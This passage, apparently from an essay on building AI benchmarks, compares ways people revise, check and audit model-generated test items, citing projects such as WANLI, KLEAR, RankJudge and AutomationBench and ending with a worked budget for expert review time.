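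Revision can also make a test harder by introducing flaws. MMLU-Pro revises MMLU by adding wrong options written by a model, and solvers score lower on it. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, reports that implausible wrong options became more common in the revision (17%, up from 7%), as did correct options marked as wrong (22%, up from 10%).

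### People revise what a model drafts

Liu and colleagues combined people and models to avoid the crowdworkers' patterns. They built WANLI, a set of 107,885 items, in four steps:

1. They trained a model on MultiNLI and used its data map to find ambiguous examples.
2. They showed GPT-3 each of these examples with four similar ones, and had it write new examples that followed the same pattern of reasoning.
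3. They kept the half on which the trained model's predictions varied most.
4. Two crowdworkers labelled each remaining example, and could also revise or reject it.

For instance, one MultiNLI example restates a 5% chance that a part is free of defects as a 95% chance that it has a defect. GPT-3 wrote a new pair in which 1% of seats are vacant and 99% are occupied.

A model trained on WANLI did better on all eight outside tests than one trained on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. Accuracy rose by 11 points on a test designed to catch models that rely on shared wording. The researchers didn't test the four steps separately, so the gain can't be credited to human review alone.

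The crowdworkers mainly labelled and rejected examples. They discarded about 9%, and only 3.5% of the examples in the final dataset contain human revisions. In pilot studies, workers with more freedom to revise often reintroduced familiar patterns, so Liu and colleagues asked for small changes that preserved the intended meaning.

Other material needs far more revision. *DisastQA* (2026), a disaster-management test, reports that people changed 80–100% of the model-written reference answers to its open-ended questions. Choosing one of three labels is much easier than writing a complete and accurate answer, so a low revision rate in one project is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

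Some projects now divide the work more formally. For *L2-Bench* (2026), a test about teaching second languages, experts write sample tasks and prompt templates, models draft new tasks from them, and experts refine the drafts. A different expert then approves each item. The team works in batches of at most 144 so it can improve the prompts before a fault affects the whole dataset.

Correction by people doesn't remove every fault. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined tests in Icelandic and found that a set of model-written questions corrected by people still contained invalid items, though it was much better than MultiWikiQA-IS. One question in MultiWikiQA-IS asked for the parents of a man the accompanying article never mentioned.

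### People write against a live model

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gave people a more adversarial role. A writer on the platform tries to produce an example that a target model gets wrong but another person gets right. Requiring another person to get it right rules out impossible questions.

Critics object that this produces unnatural items. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that the items depend on the chosen model, may give too much weight to rare events, and may concentrate on a few weaknesses the writers discovered.

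Writers may also stray from the intended task. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 58% of the examples in Adversarial NLI, a dataset made this way, required outside knowledge or additional facts. Those examples may be valid and hard, but they no longer test only whether one statement follows from another. They can still reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test misses, but a model's score on them doesn't measure its success rate on ordinary requests.

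### Reviewing generated items

In a review process, a model writes and revises the items while people decide which ones to accept. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) built harder versions of Korean exam questions this way. GPT-5.5 listed the facts behind an existing question, then wrote a new one that needed the same facts but more judgement to apply them. To pass the automated stage, a question had to meet 11 criteria, as assessed by GPT-5.5, and a weaker model had to answer it incorrectly. Of 1,964 candidates, 623 passed.

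Professional annotators reviewed 301 of these and found at least one defect in 49 (16%), most often poor readability. GPT-5.5 then revised the 49 questions using the annotators' comments, and 35 passed a second review. In eight of the 14 that failed, the revision had introduced a new flaw, which a reviewer who checked only whether the original problem was gone would have missed.

*VeRA* (2026) found a similar pattern when experts audited generated problems that a model had made harder. At first 566 of the 2,299 candidates failed, but 454 of those passed after repair. A reviewer's comments can therefore save most defective items, with much less work than writing replacements.

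The figures from Kim and colleagues may miss some factual errors, because the reviewers were professional data annotators and some of the source questions came from licensing exams in fields such as law and medicine. By Bercovich's standard, each question should have had at least one reviewer who could answer it.

Reviewing every item becomes impractical when items are long. *QUEST* (2026) describes generated research tasks that can each have more than 100 grading criteria and 2,000 lines of grading code. Checking one of these tasks took over an hour, so annotators audited only a sample.

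### Hardened tasks and sampled inspection

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), a deliberately difficult test, relies on people inspecting a sample of its tasks. Shepard and Salimans built it at Zapier, a company that connects business software. They started with the general outlines of workflows that customers had tried to automate and complained about. Three models turned these outlines into more than 1,200 tasks, with simulated applications and invented data.

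In one task, a video meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent must look up the priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the lower-priority event as rescheduled and post a summary. The researchers made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, incorrect entries with similar names and policy rules that override one another, and by making it unclear where important information was. The best model in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. Haiku 4.5 completed 1.5%, although it scored 97% on a separate set of simple workflows without these complications.

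To check that the tasks were possible, Shepard and Salimans wrote hints about which software functions to call and how to find the right inputs, without giving the input values. With the hints, even small models such as Haiku scored about 80–100%. The researchers also read samples of the tasks and audited them repeatedly, but acknowledge they couldn't review every task by hand.

Success with the hints is good evidence that most tasks can be completed and that the automatic checks accept a correct result. It doesn't show that the tasks are fair without hints, because one would also expect a jump from 1.5% to at least 80% if the instructions had left out something necessary. Giving Haiku the right tools alone raised its score only to 3.8%, so most of the improvement must have come from other parts of the hints.

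The hints may have replaced a search that a careful employee could have done, in which case the difficulty is fair, or they may have settled an ambiguity that no employee could have resolved from the records. It would help to have people who do this kind of work try a sample of the tasks without hints, to see which explanation is right.

### Where faults collect

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on which generated items most need checking. It tests judges, models that assess other models' responses. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document and planted a flaw in one turn of one conversation. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

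Automated checks reduced 1,200 pairs to 821. The researchers ran 21 judges on these and removed 118 pairs on which every judge succeeded or every judge failed, leaving 703. They then rated judges and pairs on a single scale, using

P(judge j is right about pair q) = θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q),

where θⱼ is the judge's strength and θ_q is the pair's difficulty. A pair that defeats strong judges gets a high difficulty.

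The researchers audited 120 of the 703 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, concentrated among the hardest pairs. The published test excludes those 17 and the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs, which leaves 652.

The paper's main text describes the 120 audited pairs as a random sample, but its appendix says the annotators worked through pairs that already looked suspicious. If the appendix is right, the 14% fault rate is too high for the whole set, and the concentration may partly reflect where the annotators looked.

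In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on the audit sample, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on equal numbers of pairs from different difficulty bands. The model scored more than twice as high when trained on pairs from the easiest 60% as when trained on pairs from the hardest 20%. Wrong labels among the hardest pairs would explain this, but a small model may also learn less from correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for it.

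Removing the hardest pairs without reading them weakens the test of an important ability, which is asking what an ambiguous question means. Of the 34 pairs removed this way, 23 involve an assistant that guesses the meaning instead of asking. This flaw may be hard to label consistently, since it also accounts for 11 of the 17 pairs that the annotators rejected. Removing the hardest pairs made almost no difference to the ranking of the judges, which had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.997 with the ranking that included them.

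The coding audits support targeted checking more strongly, because engineers reviewed each suspect problem. The engineers found faults in 59% of the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed and in 87% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the filter flagged.

People check random samples for a different reason, to estimate how common faults are and find ones that nobody suspected. In an audit of 150 random tasks from a synthetic programming set, *X-Coder* (2026) found that 12.7% had wrong reference solutions and the same share had wrong test outputs. In 94% of the wrong-output cases, the expected output was empty. The team added a simple filter that removed this fault from the whole dataset, including the tasks that nobody had read.

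Checking a random sample of items does little to improve the unchecked ones when their faults have no common cause. For *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test about tutoring videos, experts audited 360 of 1,322 questions, revised 16 and removed 4. If the sample was representative, about 43 of the other 962 questions need small corrections and about 11 should be removed.

### How to spend 100 expert hours

Suppose a team has a generated test of 1,000 tasks and 100 hours of expert time. Checking a task takes an hour, as in *QUEST*, and writing and reviewing a new one takes 40, as for some Terminal-Bench tasks. Suppose also that 80 tasks are faulty, with 50 of them among the 100 tasks that solvers fail most often and 30 among the other 900. (These fault counts are invented, but a 50% fault rate among the hardest tasks is close to what the SWE-bench Verified audit found.)

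A model passes 70% of the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones, so it passes 644 tasks. The team removes every faulty task it finds.

| Use of 100 hours | Expected result | Faulty tasks left | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | None | 80 of 1,000 | 64.4% |
| Writing | 2 or 3 new tasks | 80 of about 1,002 | About 64% |
| Checking 100 tasks at random | 8 faults found | 72 of 992 | 64.9% |
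| Checking the hardest 100 | 50 faults found | 30 of 950 | 67.8% |

Checking the hardest tenth of tasks finds about six times as many faults as random checking and brings the score much closer to 70%. Deleting that tenth unread would remove the same 50 faults without any expert time, but it would also remove 50 sound tasks that are probably among the most informative.

The advantage of checking the hardest tasks depends on how concentrated the faults are. If the hardest tenth had the same 8% fault rate as the rest, both kinds of checking would find eight faults. Checking the hardest tasks also misses tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. In SWE-Bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. If the generated benchmark has many tasks with weak tests, correcting only the tasks that models fail will push the score above the true figure.

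Splitting the time reduces this risk. If the team spent 50 hours checking a random half of the hardest tenth and 50 hours checking a random sample of the other 900 tasks, it would expect to find about 27 faults. If all 50 of the sampled easier tasks were sound, the team could be 95% confident that at most about 6% of the easier group was faulty.

The table makes writing tasks look like a poor use of time because it counts only faults. Checking can't add an important kind of task that the generated test lacks, such as repairs that depend on unexpected behavior in real software. But a separate test of 100 expert-written tasks would take 4,000 hours at 40 hours each, and a score of 70% on it would still have a standard error of 4.6 points. A team with only enough time to write two or three tasks may do better to use them as examples for the generator, as *L2-Bench* does with its experts' sample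 tasks.
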